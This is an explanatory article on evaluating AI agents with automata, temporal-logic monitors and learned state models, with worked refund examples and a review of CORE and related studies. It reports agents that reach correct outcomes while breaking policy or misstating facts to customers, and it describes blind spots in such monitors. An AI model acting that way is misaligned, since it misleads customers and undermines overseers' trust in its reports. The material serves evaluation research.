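# Limits of State-and-Transition Models for Evaluating AI Agents

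## What does it mean to describe a task as states and transitions?

A state-and-transition model describes a process by listing the conditions it can be in, the events that can occur, and how each event moves the process from one condition to another. Engineers have used such models for decades to check communication protocols and office workflows. Researchers now also use them to judge whether an AI agent that finished a task went about it properly. The method suits jobs like issuing a refund or updating a customer record much better than negotiation, open-ended conversation or design review, mostly because someone must be able to list a task's possible conditions and events before modeling it.

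### Agents, logs and graders

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) decides what to do next and acts by making tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to another program, made up of a function name and arguments, such as `refund(order=1182, amount=40)`. The other program executes the request and returns a result, which the model reads before choosing its next step.

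Each run leaves a log, which researchers also call a trace, transcript or trajectory. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of the run, including the agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls. Many automatic checks use only the tool calls.

When a task involves a customer, testers usually replace the real person with a user simulator, a language model or program that plays the person the agent deals with. Evaluators also often use a language model, called a judge model, to grade the agent's output or log. The judge model commonly works from a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a human grader could use equally well. Anthropic's sample rubric for a refund conversation includes whether the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration.

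A process model is another kind of grader. It formally describes a task as states, symbols and permitted transitions, and the evaluator mechanically checks the agent's log against it.

### A refund as an automaton

The simplest process model is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It has five parts, which textbooks write as $M = (Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, F)$:

- $Q$, a finite set of states;
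- $\Sigma$, a finite set of symbols, the event types that the model can tell apart;
- $\delta$, the transition function, which takes a state and a symbol and gives the next state;
- $q_0$, the start state;
- $F$, the accepting states, in which a run may properly end.

"Deterministic" means that a given state and symbol never lead to more than one next state. Many textbooks also require $\delta$ to define a next state for every pair of state and symbol. For evaluating agents, it is more convenient to leave some pairs undefined and to treat an undefined pair as an event that the task does not permit in that state.

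Suppose a shop's policy tells its support agent to verify the caller's identity, look up the order, check that the order is eligible, pay the refund and send a confirmation, in that order. That gives five symbols and six states:

| State | What has happened so far | Permitted symbol | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ (start) | nothing | `verify` | $q_1$ |
| $q_1$ | the caller proved their identity | `look_up` | $q_2$ |
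| $q_2$ | the agent found the order | `check` | $q_3$ |
| $q_3$ | the order turned out to be eligible | `refund` | $q_4$ |
| $q_4$ | the shop paid the money back | `confirm` | $q_5$ |
| $q_5$ (accepting) | the customer has a confirmation | none | none |

Before the automaton can run, something has to turn the raw log into symbols. That is the job of the labelling function, a rule or program that maps each piece of text or event to a symbol. Here it only needs to match function names and, in one case, a result: `check` stands for an eligibility check that came back positive. (To cover ineligible orders, the evaluator would add a symbol for the negative result, and a branch on which the agent declines and the run ends in a second accepting state.)

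The first example is a good log: `verify`, `look_up`, `check`, `refund`, `confirm`. The automaton starts in $q_0$. `verify` moves it to $q_1$, `look_up` to $q_2$, `check` to $q_3$, `refund` to $q_4$ and `confirm` to $q_5$. The log ends there, and the automaton accepts it because $q_5$ is an accepting state.

In a bad log, the agent never asks who is calling, and the events are `look_up`, `check`, `refund`, `confirm`. The table has no entry for `look_up` in $q_0$, so the automaton rejects at the first event. An evaluator who wants more than a yes or no can instead flag the forbidden event, leave the state unchanged and continue. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) uses this convention. Under it, the automaton stays in $q_0$ for the whole bad log, and all four events are flagged.

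### Checking the end and checking the path

Both logs end with the shop's database in the same condition: order 1182 shows a $40 refund, and the ticket is closed. A final-state check covers only the condition of the environment after the agent has finished, so it passes both. It could detect verification if the verification tool wrote a timestamp to the customer's record, but most steps in most procedures leave no such mark. A path check examines the agent's sequence of actions, so it can tell the two logs apart. The difference matters because the caller in the test happened to be the real customer, and the same agent would have paid anyone who had the order number.

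Final-state checks are useful because they don't rely on the agent's own account of events. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but Anthropic points out that success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic's refund example checks both the final state and the log. The ticket must be resolved and the refund processed, and the log must contain an identity verification, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation.

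An agent can reach the correct final state by breaking a rule or misinforming the user. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls such runs corrupt successes. It examined three models from the second half of 2025 on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and found that between 27% and 78% of the runs scored as successes were corrupt. Most of the judgments about violations came from a judge model, GPT-5, so its errors affect these figures. Many of the violations were false statements to the customer about the shop's policy or about data the agent had retrieved. Neither a final-state check nor a check of the tool calls alone would catch these.

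Path checks can also reject valid runs. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, having found that such tests are brittle and that agents regularly find valid routes the test's designers did not foresee. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order before verifying the caller, then does everything else correctly: `look_up`, `verify`, `check`, `refund`, `confirm`. If the shop's concern is that strangers should not get money, this log is harmless, but the refund automaton rejects it. Under the flag-and-carry-on convention, the log gets four flags, as many as the log with no verification. This is because the automaton flags the early look-up, moves to $q_1$ on `verify`, and then flags every remaining step because it can leave $q_1$ only on another look-up.

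The evaluator can fix this by adding one more state (order found, caller still unverified) and two more arrows. But the number of states grows quickly when steps can come in any order. The automaton then needs a state for every combination of steps already done, which means 32 states for five steps and 1,024 for ten.

### Stating a rule without listing the paths

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, avoids the listing. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. It adds to ordinary logic a few operators that speak about positions in a sequence. $\mathsf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every step from now on, $\mathsf{F}\,p$ that $p$ holds at some step, now or later, and $p\ \mathsf{U}\ q$ ("$p$ until $q$") that $q$ holds at some step and $p$ holds at every step before it. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of ways to specify and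 verify agents' plans, give as a typical ordering constraint that authentication must precede data access. The shop's version is "no refund before verification":

$$\neg\,\text{refund}\ \ \mathsf{U}\ \ \text{verify}$$

The good log satisfies this formula at its first event, and the log with the early look-up satisfies it at its second. The log without verification violates it at the third event, `refund`, where the agent did something wrong. So the formula distinguishes the harmless reordering from the dangerous omission, which the automaton above could not do.

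If the caller hangs up before giving a name, the formula fails even though nobody got a refund, because "until" requires that the verification eventually happen. The evaluator probably wants the weaker operator $\mathsf{W}$, under which $\neg\,\text{refund}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{verify}$ also holds if no refund ever occurs. Mistakes like this are easy to make and overlook because both formulas read the same in English.

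*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) describes how software automatically translates a temporal logic formula into a monitor, which reads a finite trace and returns a verdict. For the weak version of the refund rule, the monitor is itself a DFA with three states, which could be named "waiting", "kept" and "broken". From "waiting", `verify` leads to "kept", `refund` leads to "broken", and all other symbols change nothing. Once the monitor reaches "kept" or "broken", it stays there. The three states match the three verdicts that Leucker and Schallhart recommend for a run still in progress: inconclusive, true and false.

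Monitoring can happen online, during the run, or offline, on a recorded log. Some rules can be checked only offline. For example, the rule "every refund gets a confirmation", $\mathsf{G}(\text{refund} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{confirm})$, can't fail while the run continues, because the confirmation might still come. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a rule language for agents' tool calls, therefore treats the two kinds of rule differently. Rules that a partial log can already break may block a tool call before it executes, and the others are checked after the run ends. Each rule has a weight, and a finished log's score is the share of the total weight that belongs to the rules it satisfies.

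When an evaluator draws the allowed paths as an automaton, it rejects any path they forgot, so a competent agent can be penalised. Rules have the opposite problem, because they allow anything the evaluator didn't think to exclude. For example, the log `verify`, `refund` passes the rule "no refund before verification" without any eligibility check, and will pass until someone writes the missing rule. The strict automaton seems the safer default when an unauthorised step would do serious harm, but rules are much less work when a procedure has many legitimate orders.

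### Where the method comes from and why evaluators like it

Most of this began outside AI. *Finite State Machines*, a textbook chapter on protocol design, describes a communication protocol as a state machine whose current state determines which actions a process may take and which events it should expect. Van der Aalst's *The Application of Petri Nets to Workflow Management* proposed modeling business processes with Petri nets, a diagram notation that can also represent steps running in parallel. *DECLARE*, by Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst, later used constraints to describe processes too loosely structured for a fixed route, and Elkoussy and Perez name that system as the direct motivation for theirs. Runtime monitoring grew out of model checking, which examines every possible run of a system and so needs a model of it. A monitor examines only the run that took place, so it can work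 on black boxes, as Leucker and Schallhart note. This makes monitoring suitable for AI agents, because nobody has a usable formal model of the inside of a large language model.

Describing a task as states and transitions gives evaluators the same verdict every time they check the same log. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for generating tests of whether agents follow procedures, justifies its fixed checks on the log on two grounds: a final-state check cannot establish whether the agent followed the procedure, and the verdicts of judge models vary. Running a DFA also takes little computation, with one table look-up per event. When the refund automaton rejects a log, anyone can see the state, the symbol and the missing table entry, and can argue about whether the entry should be there. A repeatable verdict can still be incorrect, since an error in the table can produce the same wrong verdict on every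 run.

### What the description takes for granted

The refund automaton depends on four facts about refunds that the formalism has no means of checking.

Someone chose the five symbols in advance, one for each function that matters in the shop's software. If the agent also uses the chat to promise the caller a discount on the next order, that event has no symbol and cannot change the state. *Finite State Machines* calls symbols "abstract objects without contents", and in the table above a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund are the same event. The evaluator can create separate symbols for refunds above and below some threshold, but has to anticipate the need for them.

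The labelling function assigns each event a symbol that nobody would dispute. This takes almost no work for tool calls, because the software recorded the function name, but it would be harder for a symbol such as "explained the decision clearly".

A DFA's current state is the only information it keeps about the past. It treats any two logs that reach $q_3$ identically from then on, whether the caller passed verification on the first attempt or the ninth. An evaluator who cares about failed attempts must add states to count them, and a finite number of states can count only up to a fixed limit. A DFA therefore cannot enforce a rule that the agent send exactly as many confirmations as refunds if the number of refunds is unlimited.

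Finally, drawing the arrows means deciding every case in advance, so the evaluator knows the right verdicts before seeing any log. Anthropic's test for a good task is that two domain experts, working independently, would reach the same pass or fail verdict. Tasks governed by a written refund policy will usually meet it. But even rule-bound tasks can surprise their designers. On a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the designers had planned for, and the benchmark scored the run as a failure.

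## What do automaton-based evaluations of agents measure?

CORE, a framework that Michelakis and colleagues published in September 2025, extends the method of the refund automaton to a whole benchmark. It computes five scores for how closely the agent's tool calls followed a permitted path, rather than just accepting or rejecting a log. These scores can distinguish agents that a final-state check would rate as equal. They also have some odd properties, which are easiest to find by working through an example by hand.

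### From a prompt to an automaton

Each CORE task consists of a prompt, a starting state of a simulated world and a correct solution. The evaluator lists the function calls that matter for the prompt, and every combination of function name and arguments becomes a separate symbol. On a farm with three plants, `water_plant` gives three symbols. Arguments get no partial credit, so watering the right plant with the wrong volume counts as a different call.

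Every prompt has its own automaton, which a person verified by hand. (The more recent *MANTRA* generates its state-transition model automatically from the written procedure. That saves labor, though an error in the generated model could then pass unnoticed into the tests.)

In each state, a call has one of three effects. A progress step moves the automaton to a new state. A self-loop leaves the state unchanged, either because the call only reads information or because it writes something that makes no difference. If the automaton has no arrow for the call, CORE follows the flag-and-carry-on convention and counts the call as harmful.

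"Harmful" is broader here than in ordinary use because it covers any call that has no arrow from the current state. This convention accounts for calls that are safe in one state and dangerous in another. A bank transfer is fine after the customer authorizes it and a violation before that, so the evaluator can't put `transfer` on a list of forbidden functions. However, the convention puts an unauthorized transfer in the same category as a pointless extra call or a legitimate one that the evaluator forgot to include.

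One mistake can produce several harmful calls, as with the early look-up in the refund example. When a robot arm in one of the paper's tasks doesn't open its gripper before picking up a box, CORE counts the pick-up and the next two steps as harmful calls.

Before computing most of the scores, CORE condenses the log by deleting self-loops but keeping any harmful calls. If `R` is a harmless read, the log `A R R B` becomes `A B`, so an agent isn't penalized for looking something up twice. CORE then compares the condensed log with the task's reference paths (called "golden" in the paper), which are the routes through the automaton without loops or harmful calls.

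### The five scores

Path correctness measures how much editing would turn the agent's condensed log $x$ into a reference path $y$. It uses the Levenshtein distance $\mathrm{LD}$, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that converts one sequence into the other, and takes the best match among the reference paths:

$$\mathrm{PC}(x)=\max_{y}\left(1-\frac{2\,\mathrm{LD}(x,y)}{|x|+|y|+\mathrm{LD}(x,y)}\right)$$

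An exact match scores 1, and only an empty log scores 0. If a log has the same length $n$ as the only reference path but every call in it is wrong, the distance is $n$, the fraction is $2n/3n$, and the score is still 1/3.

The order-aware variant, which the paper abbreviates as PC-KTC, averages path correctness with a measure of whether the matching calls came in the right order:

$$\mathrm{PC\text{-}KTC}(x)=\max_{y}\left[\lambda\,\mathrm{PC}(x,y)+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1+\tau(x,y)}{2}\right],\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

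Here $\mathrm{PC}(x,y)$ is the path correctness against one reference path. Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, is 1 when all matching calls appear in the reference order and −1 when they appear in reverse. CORE sets the second term's fraction to 0.5 when there are fewer than two matching calls, because there is no order to compare. A perfect log for a task that needs only one call therefore scores 0.75.

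Prefix criticality penalizes early mistakes more than late ones. Let $N$ be the length of the condensed log, and let $m_k$ be 1 if call $k$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, counting from $k=0$:

$$\mathrm{PrefixCrit}_\beta=1-\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{N}}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}m_k\,\beta^{k},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

Despite the name, a high value is good. A smaller $\beta$ concentrates the penalty on the first few calls.

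The harmful-call rate is the plain average, $\frac{1}{N}\sum m_k$. Efficiency is the only score that uses the full log of $n$ calls, including harmless reads. It equals $\ell^{*}/n$, where $\ell^{*}$ is the length of the longest reference path that is no longer than the log. If the log is shorter than every reference path, efficiency is undefined.

### Three identical messages

In another example from the paper, the agent is prompted to send one high-priority message from Alice to Bob. The reference path is a single `send`, but the agent sends the message three times. The first call is a progress step and the other two have no arrow, so the condensed log keeps all three calls and the harm marks are 0, 1, 1.

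| Score | Calculation | Result | Value in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path correctness | $1-\frac{2\cdot 2}{3+1+2}$ | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| Order-aware variant | $0.5\cdot\frac{1}{3}+0.5\cdot 0.5$ | 0.417 | none |
| Prefix criticality, $\beta=0.5$ | $1-\frac{0.5}{0.875}\,(0.5+0.25)$ | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| Harmful-call rate | $\frac{2}{3}$ | 0.667 | 2 harmful calls |
| Efficiency | $\frac{1}{3}$ | 0.333 | 1/3 |

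The 0.50 for path correctness does not follow from the formula, but it does follow from harm-local refinement, a more lenient version that the same paper introduces. This version adds reference paths made by taking the agent's own log and either deleting each harmful call or replacing it with a read that the automaton permits at that point. If the messaging world has such a read, the log can be compared with `send`, `read`, `read`. The distance is still two edits, but the reference is longer, so the score rises to $1-\frac{4}{8}=0.50$. An appendix defines path correctness with this refinement, while the results tables list the plain and refined scores in separate columns with different values. The worked example seems to mix the two versions.

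An example about a company's terms of service has similar errors. The agent skips a required check and goes directly to enforcement. The paper's path correctness of 0.50 is right, but the order-aware score should be 0.50 instead of 0.25, and efficiency should be undefined instead of 0. These errors don't weaken the case for checking paths, but comparing another agent with CORE's figures requires knowing which version of each formula the software computes.

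Prefix criticality depends heavily on when harmful calls occur. If the agent had made two harmful calls first and then sent the message correctly, the harmful-call rate would still be 2/3, but prefix criticality would fall from 0.571 to 0.143. How the evaluator draws the automaton matters at least as much. If the evaluator had treated a repeated send as a self-loop, perhaps because the mail system discards duplicates, condensation would have removed both extra calls and only efficiency would have dropped.

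### Eight small models in simulated worlds

Michelakis and colleagues tested eight small models released between July 2024 and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The paper's text describes 14 simulated worlds with about ten tasks each, but its table lists 15 worlds. Dividing the table's totals by its averages also suggests that most worlds had fewer tasks than the text describes. For Legal Compliance, this gives 40 runs, or five tasks for each of the eight models.

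For comparison, they ran two checks from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a benchmark of tool use by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025). The state check compares the environment's final state with the correct one. The response check tests whether the agent's calls include the minimal set needed to produce the requested answer.

| Model | Released | Calls per run | Harmful calls per run | Path correctness | State check | Response check |
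|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 4.3 | 1.39 | 0.812 | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 5.0 | 2.05 | 0.715 | 71.7% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 4.4 | 1.25 | 0.744 | 80.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | April 2025 | 5.4 | 1.68 | 0.642 | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | April 2025 | 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.585 | 67.4% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 12.4 | 4.13 | 0.460 | 68.3% | 76.7% |
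| Qwen2.5 3B | September 2024 | 11.3 | 5.71 | 0.346 | 49.2% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | September 2024 | 1.9 | 0.72 | 0.508 | 49.3% | 15.9% |

The clearest argument for path scores is the comparison between Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B. Qwen2.5 7B passes the response check more often, but it needs almost three times as many calls and makes more than three times as many harmful ones. An operator would want to know this before connecting Qwen2.5 7B to a real system.

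Path scores can mislead. Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest model, makes the fewest harmful calls and beats the 7B version on path correctness, mainly because it usually gives up after about two calls. Michelakis and colleagues recommend reporting all five scores side by side instead of combining them, which seems right, though even the full set needs to be accompanied by a measure of task success.

The gap between final state and path is widest in the Legal Compliance world, where agents passed the state check in 100% of runs but had an average path correctness of 0.41. That figure is an average similarity, not the share of correct runs, and an entirely wrong log of the right length would get 0.33. Even the model that rarely gets past its second call passed the state check every time, probably because the tasks change little that the check compares. A final-state check can therefore be nearly useless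 for some tasks, but the existing response check, with a pass rate of 43.6%, already caught much of the problem here.

The name of this world also suggests a broader ability than the automaton can measure. The tools include `check_compliance`, `flag_violation` and `approve_policy`. In one task the agent must verify that the statement "Users must be informed before data collection" adheres to the company's privacy policy and, if it does, approve it. The automaton records whether the agent called the checking tool with the right arguments before approving. It has no symbol for how well the agent read the policy, because the reading leaves no trace in the calls. The evaluator also decided in advance whether the statement complies. An agent that called the checking tool, ignored the result and approved everything would get full marks on any prompt where approval is correct.

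Whether an agent gets credit for checking depends on how the evaluator defines the states. Under CORE's definitions, a read is a self-loop, which condensation deletes. A mandatory check therefore counts only if the evaluator gives it its own progress step, with separate states for "not yet checked" and "checked".

The Writing world has the same limitation. Its tools are functions such as `add_article`, `add_noun` and `add_verb`, and a sample task asks for a sentence made of the words "runs", "the", "dog" and "happy" in the correct order. Agents did badly, with 5.7 harmful calls per run and a path correctness of 0.46. These results show how well agents assemble four words through an awkward interface, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether the models can write. The paper itself lists the quality of a person's experience with the agent among the effects its symbols don't capture.

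Path scores aren't always stricter than state and response checks. In the paper's table, agents in the farm world score 20% on the state check, 22% on the response check, and 0.43 on path correctness. They mostly failed outright, but path correctness gave them partial credit for getting some steps right. These results contradict the paper's description of the farm world, which it groups with Legal Compliance as a place where the older checks stay high while CORE's scores fall.

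### Checking calls without a reference path

CORE's scores depend on someone having listed every acceptable route. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking only whether the environment could execute each call when the agent made it. The tool must exist, the arguments must have the right form, the preconditions must hold, and any value the call refers to must already be available. A deterministic program replays each run's log and stops at the first call that fails. It then computes the share of runs in which every call was executable, and the average share of a run's calls that came before the first failure.

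In a test of a newer model, GPT-5.4, on 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, the agent first wrote a plan and then followed it without checking it. It succeeded in 94% of runs, but only 47% of runs were executable from start to finish, so at least 47% of all runs reached the right result despite an invalid call. When a model verified the plan before the agent acted, the executable share rose to 94%.

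So better models still show a gap between outcome and path, but it is a different gap from CORE's. An invalid call that the environment refuses may do no damage, and this test can miss a damaging call that is executable. The three identical messages would pass unless the mail system rejected duplicates, and so would a refund to a stranger if the shop's software didn't enforce verification.

Rules in temporal logic can apply to the arguments and results of tool calls as well as function names. In the framework of Elkoussy and Perez, one rule requires that every file path, identifier or number in the agent's final answer appear in the output of an earlier tool call. Suppose two agents give the same answer to a question about a code repository, one after searching the files and the other from memory. A check of the answer alone passes both, but the rule rejects the second. This difference matters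 when the repository has changed since the model was trained.

The paper also compares seven models, including the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on artificial procedures with up to 50 required calls. All seven did worst at getting the overall order of calls right. However, the benchmark derives its rules from a reference log for each task, so it partly shares CORE's dependence on a path fixed in advance.

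### Automata learned from logs

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction. It builds an automaton to fit a collection of logs, so nobody needs to specify the correct procedure.

A labelling function first reduces each message to a symbol, typically the sender's role plus the name of the tool. The algorithm then arranges the logs in a tree, where logs that begin the same way share a branch, and merges all points that come right after the same symbol. If an agent searches, edits and searches again, both searches lead to the same state, and the path becomes a loop. Finally, the algorithm deletes any transition that occurred only once across all logs, unless it is the only way out of its state. The result always has one state per symbol plus a start state, so twelve public datasets with 6 to 42 symbols gave automata of 7 to 43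 states.

Cho and colleagues find that these small automata have a replay fitness of at least 0.997 on new logs from every dataset. Replay fitness is the share of a log's events for which the automaton has a transition. A single automaton built from the τ²-bench logs of four models from early 2025 has a transition for every event in each model's logs. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the pattern of steps more than the model does.

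A learned automaton describes what agents usually do, which may not be what they should do. If the shop's agents often skip verification, the automaton will contain an arrow for skipping it. Consistent with this, replay fitness is no better than chance at predicting whether a run failed. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, is about 0.50. On τ²-bench, the automata for successful and failed runs have exactly the same structure and differ only in how often each transition occurs.

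Cho and colleagues get much better predictions by using the automaton's states to organize other measurements. For each state, they record how often the agent visited it, how long the messages were and how many errors occurred. They also add several measures of how surprising the transitions were. A classifier trained on these features reaches an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the dataset. Much of the information in these features is not in the symbols. On logs from the coding agent SWE-agent, two of the five most useful features are message length and the error rate while editing. On the same logs, features computed from the symbol sequence alone reached an AUROC of 0.793, and the per-state features reached 0.813.

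A simple monitor can also flag a run when the agent keeps returning to the same states. On SWE-agent, it catches 95.5% of failing runs, on average about a third of the way through, and 85.9% of its alarms are correct. But 84.3% of the runs fail, so flagging every run would be correct almost as often. It would also have a slightly higher F1 score, which combines the two rates (0.914, versus 0.904 for the monitor). A stricter threshold is more useful because it raised no false alarms in the test, although it caught only 11.3% of failures.

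The compression loses three kinds of information. The labelling function drops arguments and text, such as the amount of a refund. Filtering removes transitions that occurred only once, although a rare transition may be the one a safety auditor wants to find. The merge keeps only the last symbol, which seriously limits the model's use for checking procedures.

Suppose the shop's logs contain many instances of two legitimate patterns. In one, the agent goes through `verify`, `look_up`, `check`, `refund` and `confirm`. In the other, a caller only asks about opening hours for a product's pickup point, and the agent does a single `look_up` without verification. The merged automaton has arrows from the start to `look_up` and from `look_up` to `check`, so it accepts `look_up`, `check`, `refund`, `confirm`, which is an unverified refund that no agent ever made.

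Tests with altered logs support the same conclusion. The automata reject essentially all randomly shuffled logs, so they do capture something about the order of events. They are weakest at detecting a single missing event, which is how a skipped check would appear in a log. On the three τ²-bench domains, they reject between 61% and 80% of logs with one event missing. The rate is this low partly because every state is accepting, so a log that stops early always passes.

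Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, learn the symbols as well. They train a neural network on whether runs eventually failed, and the network sorts each step into one of 16 or 32 event types with no predefined meaning. A second algorithm builds an automaton by merging histories with similar risks of failure. These automata average between 5 and 32 states and keep about 91% of the neural monitor's predictive performance, measured by area under the precision–recall curve.

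Merging hides differences here too. Huang and colleagues measured this in one state of their τ²-bench automaton, where the estimated risk of failure within three steps was 13.8%. Alongside the automaton, they ran a hand-written rule that required the agent to read something between any two changes to the data. The rule split the visits to this state into three groups. The risk was 9.8% when the agent was free to make another change, 15.8% when it had to read something first, and 30.8% when it had already broken the rule.

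They then wrote five rules about concrete tool calls in the retail domain, such as canceling an order only while it is pending. Of 265 runs that the benchmark scored as successes, 21 (about 8%) broke at least one rule. Cao and colleagues found a far higher share of corrupt successes on the older τ-bench. The two studies used different models and rules, and they also checked different material, since the five retail rules cover only tool calls and not what the agent told the customer.

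## What makes a task resist this description?

People who call a task "too open-ended for a state machine" may have any of four problems in mind. The right verdict may depend on more of the past than a finite number of states can record (memory). Competent people may disagree about which symbol a sentence stands for (labelling). It may be unclear what counts as a good result until the work is under way (criteria). Or the verdict may depend on what another person is thinking, such as whether a customer believed what the agent told them (hidden state). These problems need different remedies, since a more powerful automaton solves most memory problems but doesn't help with the other three.

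### Memory

Because a DFA treats all histories that reach the same state alike from then on, an evaluator can let two histories share a state only if every possible continuation deserves the same verdict after both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, turns this observation into an exact test. Let $L$ be the set of logs that should pass. Two histories $x$ and $y$ are equivalent when no continuation $z$ separates them:

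$$x \sim y \iff \text{for every } z:\ \ xz \in L \Leftrightarrow yz \in L$$

A DFA for $L$ exists exactly when this relation sorts all histories into a finite number of classes, and the smallest such DFA has one state per class. (The count includes a class for histories that no continuation can rescue. The refund automaton does without that state because it leaves forbidden transitions undefined.)

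The rule "no refund before verification", in the version that also passes if no refund ever occurs, sorts histories into three classes, however long the log gets. The empty history and `look_up` are equivalent, because in both cases the agent still has to verify the caller before issuing a refund. The history `verify` belongs to a different class, because the continuation `refund` is allowed after `verify` but is a violation after `look_up`. Histories with an unverified refund form the last class, because no later action can repair them. These classes are the "waiting", "kept" and "broken" states of the monitor for this rule.

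The theorem also explains why no DFA can require exactly as many confirmations as refunds when the number of refunds is unlimited. A log of three refunds followed by three confirmations passes, but a log of five refunds followed by three confirmations fails, so the histories of three and five refunds need different states. The same argument applies to any two different numbers of refunds, so there are infinitely many classes.

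Richer machines can repair many cases of this kind:

- A pushdown automaton adds a stack, a memory that it can read only from the top. It can match confirmations against refunds, and it can check that an agent which interrupted one job for another returned to the first. It can't check that three unlimited counts are equal, for example refunds, confirmations and ledger entries.
- A register automaton stores values and compares later ones with them. It can check that the agent refunded the same order that the customer named, even if there is no limit on the number of possible order numbers.
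- A timed automaton adds clocks, for rules such as "confirm within 24 hours".

Evaluators often don't need these machines, because real tasks have limits. If the shop never lets more than 20 refunds wait for confirmation and forbids confirmations in advance, 21 states are enough.

The memory an agent has is also easily confused with the memory its evaluator needs. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies agents by what their software lets them store between steps. If an agent's memory is bounded, a finite automaton can describe the set of possible logs. If the agent has a stack, describing that set takes a pushdown automaton. If the agent can freely read and rewrite unlimited storage, many questions about what it might do have no general algorithm.

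In their example, a user asks an agent to book a flight to London for under $500. One agent design fills a fixed set of slots (destination, date, budget), another keeps a stack of subtasks such as checking the calendar, and a third can accumulate notes without limit. But the same three-state monitor can check the rule "no booking before the user confirms" for all three designs. The undecidable questions are about every log an agent could produce, while an evaluator with a finished log only has to check that one.

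### Ten steps in any order

Even when a finite number of states is enough, the description may be too large to write down. Suppose registering a new supplier takes ten steps, which can be done in any order. An evaluator who lists the reference paths needs $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ of them. CORE's path correctness takes the best match over all reference paths, so a direct implementation would compute about 3.6 million edit distances for every log.

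A DFA can represent the task with the 1,024 states mentioned earlier, one for each combination of completed steps. Van der Aalst's *On the Representational Bias in Process Mining* gives the same count, along with 5,120 transitions between the states. By the Myhill–Nerode test, no smaller DFA is possible, because any two different sets of completed steps need different steps to finish the job. Petri nets avoid this state explosion by representing each step separately, so they need only the ten steps and 20 local states, one before and one after each step.

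A constraint-based model is just as small. It has ten rules, each requiring that a certain step occur once, and no ordering rule at all. If one of the steps must come before another, the evaluator adds one rule:

| Description | Any order | One step must precede another |
|---|---|---|
| Reference paths | 3,628,800 | 1,814,400 |
| DFA states | 1,024 | 768 |
| Rules | 10 | 11 |

Some benchmark designers respond by checking the outcome instead of the path the agent took. *MCPVerse* (2025), a test of tool use with a very large set of possible actions, does this and acknowledges that it can't evaluate every valid path. A script examines changes to files and other state, and a language model compares textual answers with the correct one.

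Researchers who studied office software met the same difficulty long before AI agents existed, in knowledge-intensive processes, where the next step depends on an expert's judgment of each case. In *Flexible Process Notations for Cross-organizational Case Management Systems*, Slaats (2015) writes that such work needs more flexibility than traditional production work, and that excessive constraints make it frustrating and inefficient.

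One response was the declarative approach of the Declare system, which permits everything that no rule forbids. *Declarative workflows* (van der Aalst, Pesic and Schonenberg, 2009) illustrates it with a hospital patient who may have a fracture. A specialist must examine the patient first. The patient must receive at least one of four treatments (a sling, a cast, fixation or surgery), but never both a cast and fixation. Every treatment except the sling requires an X-ray beforehand. Rehabilitation should follow surgery, but this rule is optional, and ignoring it only triggers a warning. Doctors may give medication or repeat the examination whenever they like.

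The rule about casts and fixation, $\neg(\mathsf{F}\,\text{cast} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{fixation})$, would be awkward to draw as a flowchart because the doctor has no fixed moment for choosing between them. The optional rule also helps evaluators separate what a good agent usually does from what every agent must do. However, the rules constrain which treatments may follow which events, but not the diagnosis, so the log `examination`, `sling` satisfies every rule even if the specialist missed a broken arm.

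Van der Aalst, Weske and Grünbauer offer another response in *Case Handling*. They define the state of a case by the information present instead of by the activities workers have completed. In the shop, the file would have fields for the caller's confirmed identity, the order record and the result of the eligibility check. The refund would become available once all three had values, so an early look-up would do no harm.

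The paper motivates this design with the image of a blind surgeon, who sees only the information for the current step and performs only the actions listed for it. Working this way in a hospital would endanger lives. The paper argues that process models generally can't represent everything the experts know or every situation that might occur. Case-handling software deals with this by leaving the decision to the worker. An evaluator can't do the same, because it has to grade that decision.

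### Labelling

All of these models assume that their input is already in symbols, and Koohestani and colleagues make this assumption explicit. In their framework, something outside the automaton converts raw observations, including the user's messages, into symbols from a finite set. Arguments that could take unlimited values, such as free text, must also be reduced to a finite number of categories. When the input is a sentence, this conversion can take most of the effort.

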